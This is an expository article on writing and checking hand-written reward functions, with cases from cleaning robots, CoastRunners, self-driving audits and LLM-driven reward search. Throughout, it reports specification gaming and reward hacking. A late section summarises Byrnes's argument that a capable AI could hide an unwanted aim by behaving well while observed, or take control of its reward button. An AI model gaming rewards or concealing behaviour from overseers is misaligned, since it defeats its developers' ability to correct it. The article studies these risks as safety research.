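# Checking hand-written reward functions and defining everyday concepts in code

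## What a reward function is and what it means for one to be correct

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a piece of code called the reward function gives a number to each step or outcome, and the training procedure changes the system so that it collects larger numbers. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, and AI companies use it to make language models better at mathematics and programming. When people write a reward function by hand, as a formula or a few lines of code, they need to know whether it rewards what they want. This is hard to check even in small examples, and harder when the goal involves an everyday word such as "fair" or "harm", which they must define in terms a program can compute.

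### A reward function for a cleaning robot

Take a robot that vacuums a room. It has a camera, a bumper that registers knocks and a battery meter, and this code runs once per step:

```python
def reward(camera, bumper, battery):
    r = -camera.dirty_tiles      # dirt the camera can see
    r -= 5 * bumper.hits         # knocks against furniture
    r -= 0.1 * battery.used      # energy spent in this step
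    return r
```

A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each situation, for example "drive to the nearest dirty tile and vacuum it". One complete run of behaviour, from start to finish, is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*. Training looks for a policy whose return is high on average. (Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Nothing here depends on it.)

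Suppose the room has four dirty tiles, a run lasts ten steps, and each step of movement uses one unit of battery. The camera sees the whole room unless the robot faces the wall. A robot that vacuums a tile every second step sees 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 dirty tiles. Its return is −17, with −16 from the dirt and −1 from energy use. A robot that stays on its dock sees four dirty tiles at all ten steps and gets −40, which is sensibly lower. But a robot that turns to the wall on its first step and stays there sees no dirt, so it gets −0.1, the highest return of the three.

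The program can use only the readings from its three sensors, and none of them measures whether the room is clean, so the problem is not an ordinary programming bug. "Dirty tiles in the camera image" is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat this substitution as a normal step in the work. Nobody can measure a goal such as "maximize happiness" directly, so the designer has to find proxies for it. If a proxy is easy to game, they suggest adding others until the only way to satisfy them all is to do roughly what the designer wanted.

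Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a cleaning robot that earns its reward when the office is free of messes, and suggested that it might disable its own vision or cover the messes over. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small version. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. Osei wanted the dirt in the bin, but the reward counts cells that a simple sensor does not read as dirty, so dirt under a rug counts as clean. Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. On the sensor's count, the policy that covers dirt averaged 24.0 and the policy that carries dirt to the bin averaged 23.9, although the covering policy put nothing in the bin and the carrying policy put in an average of 3.6 units. Osei then trained a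 neural network on the sensor's count, with some added guidance towards the dirt and the bin. It finished with 23 out of a possible 24 and an empty bin. The training used a single layout, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Correctness as agreement between rankings

Nobody has a true number for a tidy room, so it would be too much to ask that a reward function return the right numbers. It is enough if it puts behaviour in the right order. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the usual formalism. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each move from a state $s_t$, by an action $a_t$, to the next state $s_{t+1}$. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ and the score of a policy $\pi$ are then

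$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)],$$

where the expectation is an average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. The score $J$ puts all policies in an order, from worst to best. The people who want the robot have an order in mind too, however vaguely. It comes from their *intended objective*, which is what they want whether or not they have managed to write it down. A written reward function is correct if it ranks policies as the intended objective does.

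Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the corresponding failure exact. Two reward functions conflict if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$, so that a change for the better by one is a change for the worse by the other. Ties do not count as conflicts, which makes this a slightly more forgiving standard than full agreement. (When two reward functions agree over every possible policy is a question with theorems of its own.)

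Their example is another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that the owner values at 1 point each. A reward function that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen never reverses the owner's order, though it produces some ties. One that gives points only for the attic does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Coarse values can also be harmless or harmful. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, giving 1 point for each never reverses the order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward function ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 to the owner. Telling whether an omission or a coarse value is harmful therefore requires knowing what the owner values.

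The definition requires a reward function to rank policies correctly, and a function that ranks every individual run correctly can still fail it. For example, a cleaning robot's reward function might give a return of 10 to a run that leaves the room clean, 0 to a run spent on the dock, and −50 to a run that smashes a lamp. Most owners would accept that order. But a robot that cleans in nine runs out of ten and smashes a lamp in the tenth averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, while one that never leaves its dock averages 0. The reward function therefore prefers the robot that smashes lamps, and an owner with valuable lamps would not. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses these same numbers for a car that drives, parks or crashes.

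A correct reward function does not guarantee a good system, because the system can learn some other goal that happened to coincide with reward during training. The forum post *Reward Function Design* calls this problem goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour; only the latter is a fault in the code.

### Why reading the code does not settle it

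OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure, which occurred in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The boat they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

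Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specification in a way its designers did not want. Someone who read the scoring rule beforehand would have pictured a boat hitting targets as it went down the course. The rule does not include the lagoon or how soon targets reappear, which are features of the environment. If each target had appeared only once, the same rule might well have produced a boat that raced.

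Whether a flaw in a reward function shows up also depends on how well the training procedure searches. A weaker learner might never have found the lagoon, and its designers would have gone on thinking the score was a fine reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that, in general, when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to it. So a reward function that has worked well can start to fail because the training got better, even if nobody has edited it.

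One small study offers some direct evidence on how well experts read reward code. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a toy game, in which a creature on a 4-by-4 grid must keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward functions were just weighted sums of hunger and thirst. The participants could also look at an expert's ranking of twelve trajectories, with video clips. They picked the reward function that trained the better policy 65 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. When the researchers added a score for how closely each reward function's ranking matched the expert's, the figure rose to 93 percent, and to 95 percent with a chart as well. The "expert" was really the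 game's own performance measure, so the score came from a cleaner source than a designer would normally have. Still, since the participants did poorly with two variables when they didn't have the score, it is hard to be confident that practitioners could judge a reward function with ten by reading it.

Automatic checks on the code do not show that a reward function is correct. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes a language model writing eight reward functions for a simulated robot that has to press a button. All eight passed the checks, but the best of the resulting policies succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never did. The reward function behind the worst policy may still have ranked policies correctly. For example, a reward given only when the button is pressed ranks policies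 correctly but may teach nothing, because a beginner never presses the button and so never receives the reward. Neither poor training results nor good results from a weak learner therefore show by themselves whether the ranking is right.

### Verification, validation and three questions

Software engineers distinguish *verification* from *validation*. Verification checks that a program meets its specification, a written statement in code or logic of what a system should do. Validation checks that the specification describes what its writers want. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* cites Barry Boehm, who in 1984 expressed the distinction as two questions: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" AI safety researchers have kept the distinction, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists validating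 the desired properties and verifying the finished system as separate tasks.

A mathematical proof covers every possible input to a program, while tests cover only a finite number (*Intent Formalization*, 2026). But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's collection of small programs in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, includes 182 deliberately mismatched examples, all of which pass verification.

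Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explain why nobody can simply verify the specification as well. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. For example, a vacuum cleaner designed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and able to empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Proving that $\psi$ is desirable would require a formal definition of "desirable", which doesn't exist. If somebody wrote one, it would be another specification to validate.

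A reward function is both a program, which someone can check against its author's notes, and the specification for the policy that training produces. This raises three separate questions about it.

Verification checks whether the code does what its author meant. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that incorrect signs, poor scaling or a forgotten failure condition can give high returns without success at the task. In the five lines above, a plus sign in front of the bumper term would reward the robot for hitting chairs. Ordinary testing catches many of these errors.

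A reward function can compute exactly what its writer meant and still not match the word used. The writer of the five lines meant "few dirty tiles in the camera image", and the code computes that, but a room with dirt under the rug is not "clean".

A reward function can match the ordinary meaning of a word such as "clean" and still leave out things people care about. Amodei and colleagues worried that a cleaning robot might leave a room spotless but knock over a vase, or throw out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A designer could add a limit on force, and then another limit for each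 new problem, but some writers believe that a list covering all human values would be too complex for anyone to finish.

### Written and learned rewards in 2026

Hand-written rewards are still standard in robotics. They are usually weighted sums, and designers reuse the weights from one project to the next. *Fingers as Legs* (2026), a paper on a robot hand that walks on its fingers, started from the published reward for a four-legged robot, which puts a weight of +0.5 on the time the feet spend in the air and −5 on a term for keeping the body level. The hand moved faster after its designers wrote a reward for hands. Language models now write much of this code, but it is usually still a short Python function, and the same three questions apply.

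The other main use is in training language models on mathematics and programming. There the reward comes from a *grader*, a program that marks the model's output, for instance by comparing an answer with the known one or by running a set of tests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained this way. An early version, trained only on such rules, mixed languages in its text, which a check on the answer does not detect. DeepSeek added later stages of training, partly on human preferences, to fix this.

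The usual alternative to writing a reward function by hand is to learn one from people's preferences. People judge outputs, often by saying which of two is better, and a second model learns to predict their judgements and supplies the reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify one. However, the learned model can be wrong where the people were wrong or where it generalises badly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using a program wherever the task allows, because a program returns the same score every time and flattery can't change it. A program can still reward the wrong behaviour, though, as the CoastRunners score did. Developers tend to use both methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for code, logic and instruction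 following, and a learned model that compares answers for tasks nobody knows how to check with rules.

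## Reward functions for self-driving cars, and tuning a reward by its results

Self-driving cars are a good test of hand-written rewards because many research groups have published reward functions for them and most people agree on what very bad driving looks like. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They looked for faults in the reward functions without training anything. They studied ten papers closely, and only one gave a thorough account of how its reward worked and when a run ended. For the other nine, they wrote to the authors.

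### Eight checks on nineteen papers

The table lists their eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward function, and failing one of the others is a warning sign.

| Check | What it looks for | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour that usually helps, rather than for the outcome | 13 of 19 papers use shaping; 2 more arguably do |
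| Preference order | Two drives that the reward function ranks the opposite way from people | 7 of the 9 rewards with enough detail to score |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk 16–17-year-old causes |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained car that earn it reward | No catastrophic case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
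| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that no term measures | No count; passenger comfort is the main example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count; a crash penalty plus a repair-cost penalty is the example |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the trained car behaves | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 papers |

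*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for steps that seem helpful so that learning goes faster. An untrained car that is rewarded only for arriving may never get a reward, so designers add rewards for staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. One paper's reward function penalised the car for having its turn signal on. These are rules of thumb about how to drive, and it is easy to think of situations where following them would be a mistake. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

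One kind of shaping provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely had that guarantee. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the objective either, so readers could not tell which terms the designers cared about for their own sake. The racing car's designers did notice a drawback, writing that the car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which kept it from taking the best line.

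To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rather the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from the racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply, so the count for road driving is six out of eight.

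The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, uses a reward function that gives 1 point for each metre of progress and takes away 2 points if the car leaves its lane completely. A car that is wrecked loses 0.00002 points, which it can regain by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds where papers did not state them, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result.

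### How large a crash penalty has to be

Suppose a route is 10 km long, the car earns 1 point per kilometre, and a crash loses the car $c$ points and ends the trip. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores $5 - c$, and staying parked scores 0. With $c = 3$, the crash scores 2, which is higher than staying parked. Any penalty above 5 ranks the crash below staying parked.

That is still a weak requirement, because real policies crash on some trips and not on others. The risk-tolerance check asks what mixture of good trips and crashes would score the same as not driving at all. If a share $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the mixture breaks even with parking when

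$$10p + (1-p)(5-c) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c-5}{10}.$$

With $c = 100$ this gives 9.5 successful trips for each crash. The successful trips cover 95 km and the failed one covers 5 km, so the reward function gives a parked car the same score as one that crashes once per 100 km. For any $c$, the scores are equal at one crash per $c$ kilometres. More directly, a car that drives $D$ kilometres and crashes $N$ times gets $D - cN$ points, which is more than a parked car gets whenever $D/N$ is greater than $c$.

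Choosing a crash penalty therefore means choosing an acceptable crash rate, even if the designer only wanted a number that looked large beside the others. Knox and colleagues compared the rates with estimates for American drivers. Their figures imply that a drunk 16–17-year-old has a crash about every 2,000 km, and that a sober one drives 37 times as far between crashes, roughly 75,000 km. These figures count only crashes reported to the police, so they leave out minor bumps. To hold the car to the standard of a sober teenager, the penalty in the example would have to be about 75,000, so a designer who wrote 100 would have set it too low by a factor of 750.

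Even a large crash penalty can be lenient, depending on the reward's other terms. The most cautious reward in the audit is from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracts $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a crash at $v$ metres per second, or about 2,300 points at the system's average speed. Each trip is only about 40 metres long, and a car that doesn't move loses one point per second until time runs out at 120 seconds. A successful trip scores −31 and a parked car scores −120, so each success gains 89 points over parking, and 25 successes make up for a crash. Twenty-five trips of 40 metres are 1 km, so a car that crashes slightly less than once per kilometre would score higher than one that stays parked. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate of the drunk teenager.

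The usual defence of low crash penalties is that high ones stop the car from learning. A beginner crashes constantly, so if the penalty is very high, the best thing it can do is stay still, and then it never gets any practice. This is a problem with how to train the car, and it gives no reason to want a car that crashes every kilometre. Knox and colleagues accept that the problem can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or adding shaping openly as a separate term. They also argue that a low penalty is a poor fix, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes without making the car stay still depends on how well it currently drives, and would have to rise as it improves. They propose deciding on the true penalty first, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it in stages to the true value. They did not test this, and left it for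 later research to demonstrate.

Points for progress are also hard to set. If they depend on the share of the route completed, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. "Obeying the law" is even harder to score, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and prison, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. The researchers suggest expressing everything in money where possible. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which gives designers something better than a guess.

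### Driving rewards since the audit

Later work suggests practice has changed only a little. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the papers it covered still added the reward terms together, often with weights tuned by hand. The simplest and most common crash penalty was a fixed number, the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out comfort. The only method Abouelazm and colleagues found for validating a driving reward was Knox and colleagues' list of checks, which they thought impractical to apply by hand in complicated traffic. They suggested starting instead from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations automatically.

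*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes weighted sums as the typical form, and warns that too many terms make tuning harder and can give the car conflicting incentives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists at least 18 weights, including a weight of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. Shaping is still common. For example, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the middle of the lane and uses a fixed crash penalty.

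The crash calculation also gives odd results for some newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving out the terms for speed, progress and smoothness, a car that arrives twice and hits another vehicle five times scores the same as a parked one, and three arrivals offset hitting five pedestrians. The paper is about controlling rare risks, so the reward is presumably not the car's only safeguard. No count comparable to "seven out of nine" seems to exist for rewards published since the audit, so it is hard to say how typical this is.

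A reward function with a lenient crash penalty may still produce cars that rarely crash. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes simulated cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by driving among copies of themselves. The cars earn 0.25 points per waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At 50 km/h, a car earns about 3.6 points per kilometre and loses at most 2.4 for a crash. Counting only those two terms, a car that crashes every 0.7 km scores about the same as a parked one. Yet Gigaflow, the earlier system whose reward design the paper followed, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

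When a crash ends the run, the car loses all the points it would have earned afterwards, and on an ordinary road it gives up very few points to avoid crashing. A good enough learner will therefore avoid the crash whatever the penalty. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely means giving up many points, for instance when the car must wait a long time behind a lorry, or when the car cannot drive safely and ought to stay parked. The risk-tolerance check therefore tests whether the reward function favours the right choice in hard cases, but it is a poor predictor of how often a well-trained car will crash.

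Sisask and colleagues also found a loophole of the kind that was missing from the audit. Their training program represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises any car that touches the line. Some cars learned to avoid the line by swerving into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in the CARLA simulator. In the other 84 percent, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts that as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction, but the training program does not. Two groups of competent programmers had defined "running a red light" differently. Gigaflow had very few such violations, although its rule was much like theirs as far as Sisask and colleagues know, so cars do not always learn to exploit the loophole.

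Some researchers have tried to change the form of the reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) repeats Knox and colleagues' complaints about risk tolerance and ranking, and arranges the objectives by priority instead of adding them up, so that progress can't make up for a crash. But if safety came strictly first, the car would never move, since any movement carries some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that an earlier system of this kind needed a hand-set threshold for each objective, and a threshold for safety is in effect an acceptable crash rate. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) writes the reward as a small state machine. A model checker, which examines every state the machine can reach, can then confirm that no other reward makes up for unsafe behaviour.

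### Tuning a reward until the results look right

All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards used much the same method. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched the car drive, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues think this is legitimate when the designer is openly adjusting a shaping term, or when watching the car has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is. Otherwise, the designer is changing the definition of the task to suit one learning algorithm.

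Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how trial-and-error tuning affects reward functions. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people from four US universities design reward functions this way. Most were PhD students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course covering it in depth.

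The task was the hunger-and-thirst game that Muslimani and colleagues later used. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and the creature becomes thirsty at random. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The ten best-performing entries earned a $10 bonus.

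Booth and colleagues called a reward function valid if its best policy also earned the highest possible true score, wherever the food and water were. By this definition, 53 percent of participants submitted an invalid one. Many of the invalid functions still worked in easy layouts. Of all submissions, 83 percent worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

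One participant's numbers show how this happens:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant explained these rewards as ratings of four situations, with being fed and not thirsty the best and being hungry and thirsty the worst. They are sensible as ratings, but training maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run. The best policy under this reward function is therefore to stay at the water and keep drinking, which collects 0.3 at nearly every step, and never eat. Of all participants, 83 percent described choosing numbers by how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all of them (97 percent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

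The study also found *overfitting*, meaning that a reward function works with the algorithm its designer happened to use but badly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 had discarded a reward function that, with at least one of the algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. One participant's discarded reward function scored about 138,000 over all of training, while the submitted one scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

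This definition is broad, since a participant who chose well for one algorithm still counts as overfitting if another algorithm would have favoured a different choice. But a larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the game by how well a simple learner did with each. Then they changed one of the learner's settings, either how fast it learned or how heavily it discounted later rewards, and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. All of this comes from one small game, but it gives a reason to doubt that a good result with one learner is good evidence of the quality of the reward function itself.

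### Language models running the same loop

Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to language models. Text2Reward, from that year, produced reward functions as Python code that researchers could plug straight into training. Eureka, also from 2023, turned the writing of such code into a search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) and *RDA* (2026) describe how it works:

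1. A person supplies a description of the task and a metric that scores a trained policy, such as its success rate.
2. A language model reads the description and the simulator's code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
3. The system trains a policy on each one.
4. The metric picks the best policy, and the system keeps the reward function that produced it.
5. The language model receives that reward function with statistics from training, such as the average, lowest and highest value of each term, and writes a new batch.

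According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the original used GPT-4 and tried hundreds of candidates. Its rewards beat the human-written ones on most of its tasks. The search was less varied than one would expect from the number of candidates. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows two candidates from one batch that differ in little more than a variable name, which is "forward_velocity_reward" in one and "velocity_reward" in the other.

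Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, replaced Eureka's habit of always building on the latest winner with a search tree. Each node of the tree stores a reward function, the idea behind it, its score on the metric and the feedback from training. To choose where to work next, the program moves down the tree, at each level taking the child node with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}}+\sigma(v)\right).$$

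Here $Q$ reflects the best scores found at or below the node, and $N$ counts visits, so the square root favours nodes that the search has visited less. The last term is the language model's estimate of whether the reward function could produce an expert policy, rescaled by $\sigma$. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks over time, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has scored well.

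The language model then writes new reward functions from the chosen node in one of five ways. It can add or remove a term, change the weights, borrow terms from other high-scoring nodes, reason from the history of the branch, or try something unlike anything in the tree. The program trains a policy with each new reward function, sends any error messages back to the model to fix the code, and updates the scores up the tree.

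Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with 80 reward functions per method. They scaled the results so that a policy trained directly on the metric scores 0 and one trained on the human-written reward scores 1. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 1.70 and 0.63. The GPT-4o averages exaggerate both methods' advantage because on one task, opening a cabinet, training on the human-written reward barely beat training on the metric, so even a small improvement produces a huge ratio. Without that task, the averages are about 1.3 for RF-Agent and 1.2 for Eureka, still better than the human-written rewards but by a more believable margin.

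Eureka uses the same human-made metric to guide its search, choose the best reward function and report its results. For the four-legged "Ant" robot, the metric is forward speed, so a fast gait scores well even if it would shake a real robot to pieces. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* calls this dependence on a human-made metric Eureka's key limitation, since the system cannot determine for itself what good performance is.

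This arrangement usefully keeps the true objective (the metric) separate from the shaping (the generated code), as Knox and colleagues recommended. But the metric then needs the same checks as any other reward function. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) applies the loop to driving and uses the success rate as its metric. A success rate scores both a crash and a parked car as 0. If it is the only metric, a car that arrives once in a hundred trips and crashes on the other 99 ranks above one that stays parked.

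RDA, a newer system, has a model examine images of the behaviour to find what went wrong, whereas Eureka provides only numbers. *MLREF* (2026) edits individual terms of a reward function instead of rewriting the whole function. Neither change removes the risk of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained every policy with one algorithm on its default settings, so their winning reward functions may suit that algorithm in particular.

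### When bad behaviour stops being visible

People and language models both tune a reward by training a system, looking at what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like the result. Steven Byrnes, who works on making future reinforcement-learning systems safe, calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and argues that it will eventually fail. He was answering a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, who expect powerful AI to learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards built from measurable signals. For example, if a user wanted to get fitter, the AI's reward could depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's feedback would correct the reward when it went wrong.

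Byrnes agrees that the loop works well today. If the CoastRunners boat goes in circles, its designers can see the problem and add waypoints to the reward. His argument is about an AI that plans very well in the real world and has picked up an aim its designers did not want. Such an AI could work out that they will switch it off or edit it if they notice, and it would plan around that like any other obstacle. The simplest plan is to behave well while they are watching. The designers then learn nothing from its good behaviour, and they see no errors to correct. There might be warnings first, such as clumsy attempts at concealment. Byrnes expects developers to adjust the training until the warnings disappear, and then to believe they have solved the problem.

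The argument requires both an unwanted aim and enough skill to hide it. A car that drives round a red line has neither the knowledge nor the planning ability to hide anything. Byrnes also limits the claim to systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. He thinks the apparent good nature of language models in 2025 was some evidence that they really were good-natured, because they had learned mostly by imitating human writing.

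A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to make AI more capable. An AI that writes convincing papers with false results, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work, is not much use. If patches keep failing as systems improve, progress will stall until someone finds a real solution, which should help with safety as well.

Byrnes answered that developers can get useful work without a real solution. They could reward the AI by pressing a button, but only once they are sure the work has succeeded, for example when the money has arrived in the bank. The AI would be very profitable until it could take control of the button. The reader objected that waiting for people to check everything would lose most of the value of automation, and that in many fields checking work is much easier than doing it.

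I think Byrnes has the stronger argument on one point. Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers can see, but the dispute is about faults that nobody can see. It is an open question whether the same techniques would fix both, and neither side has evidence about the kind of AI systems they are discussing.

Knox and colleagues' crash calculation works out the reward the code would give each of two imagined drives. It does not require observing a trained system, so a system that behaves well only when observed cannot affect the result. However, someone has to think of the right drives to compare.

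## Mathematical tests of whether two reward functions agree

If a reward function is correct when it ranks policies as the intended objective does, checking it means comparing two rankings. Researchers have worked out exactly when two reward functions rank policies the same way, and have ways to measure how far apart the functions are when they don't. Unlike the checks on driving rewards, which compared a few imagined drives, these methods cover every policy at once. However, most of them require a second reward function that someone already trusts.

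### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking. A less obvious harmless change is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

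$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay.

Suppose a robot can be at its dock, at a pile of rubbish or at a bin, in that order along a corridor. It starts at the dock, and the run ends when it carries the rubbish to the bin. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at the pile and 0 at the dock and the bin.

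| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Dock to pile | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the pile | 0 | −1 |
| Pile back to dock | 0 | −10 |
| Pile to bin | 20 | 10 |

The original and shaped rewards give the same discounted total on each of the three routes below, although their columns look like instructions for different jobs. A robot that goes straight to the pile and then to the bin gets 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 from the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 from the shaped one. If it waits one step at the pile, it gets 16.2 from both. If it walks back and forth between dock and pile forever, it gets 0 from both, because the discount shrinks each loss of 10 in the shaped reward to the size of the gain before it.

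This works for every policy. In the sum of the shaped rewards along a run, every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The starting state's potential remains, but it is the same whatever the robot does next.

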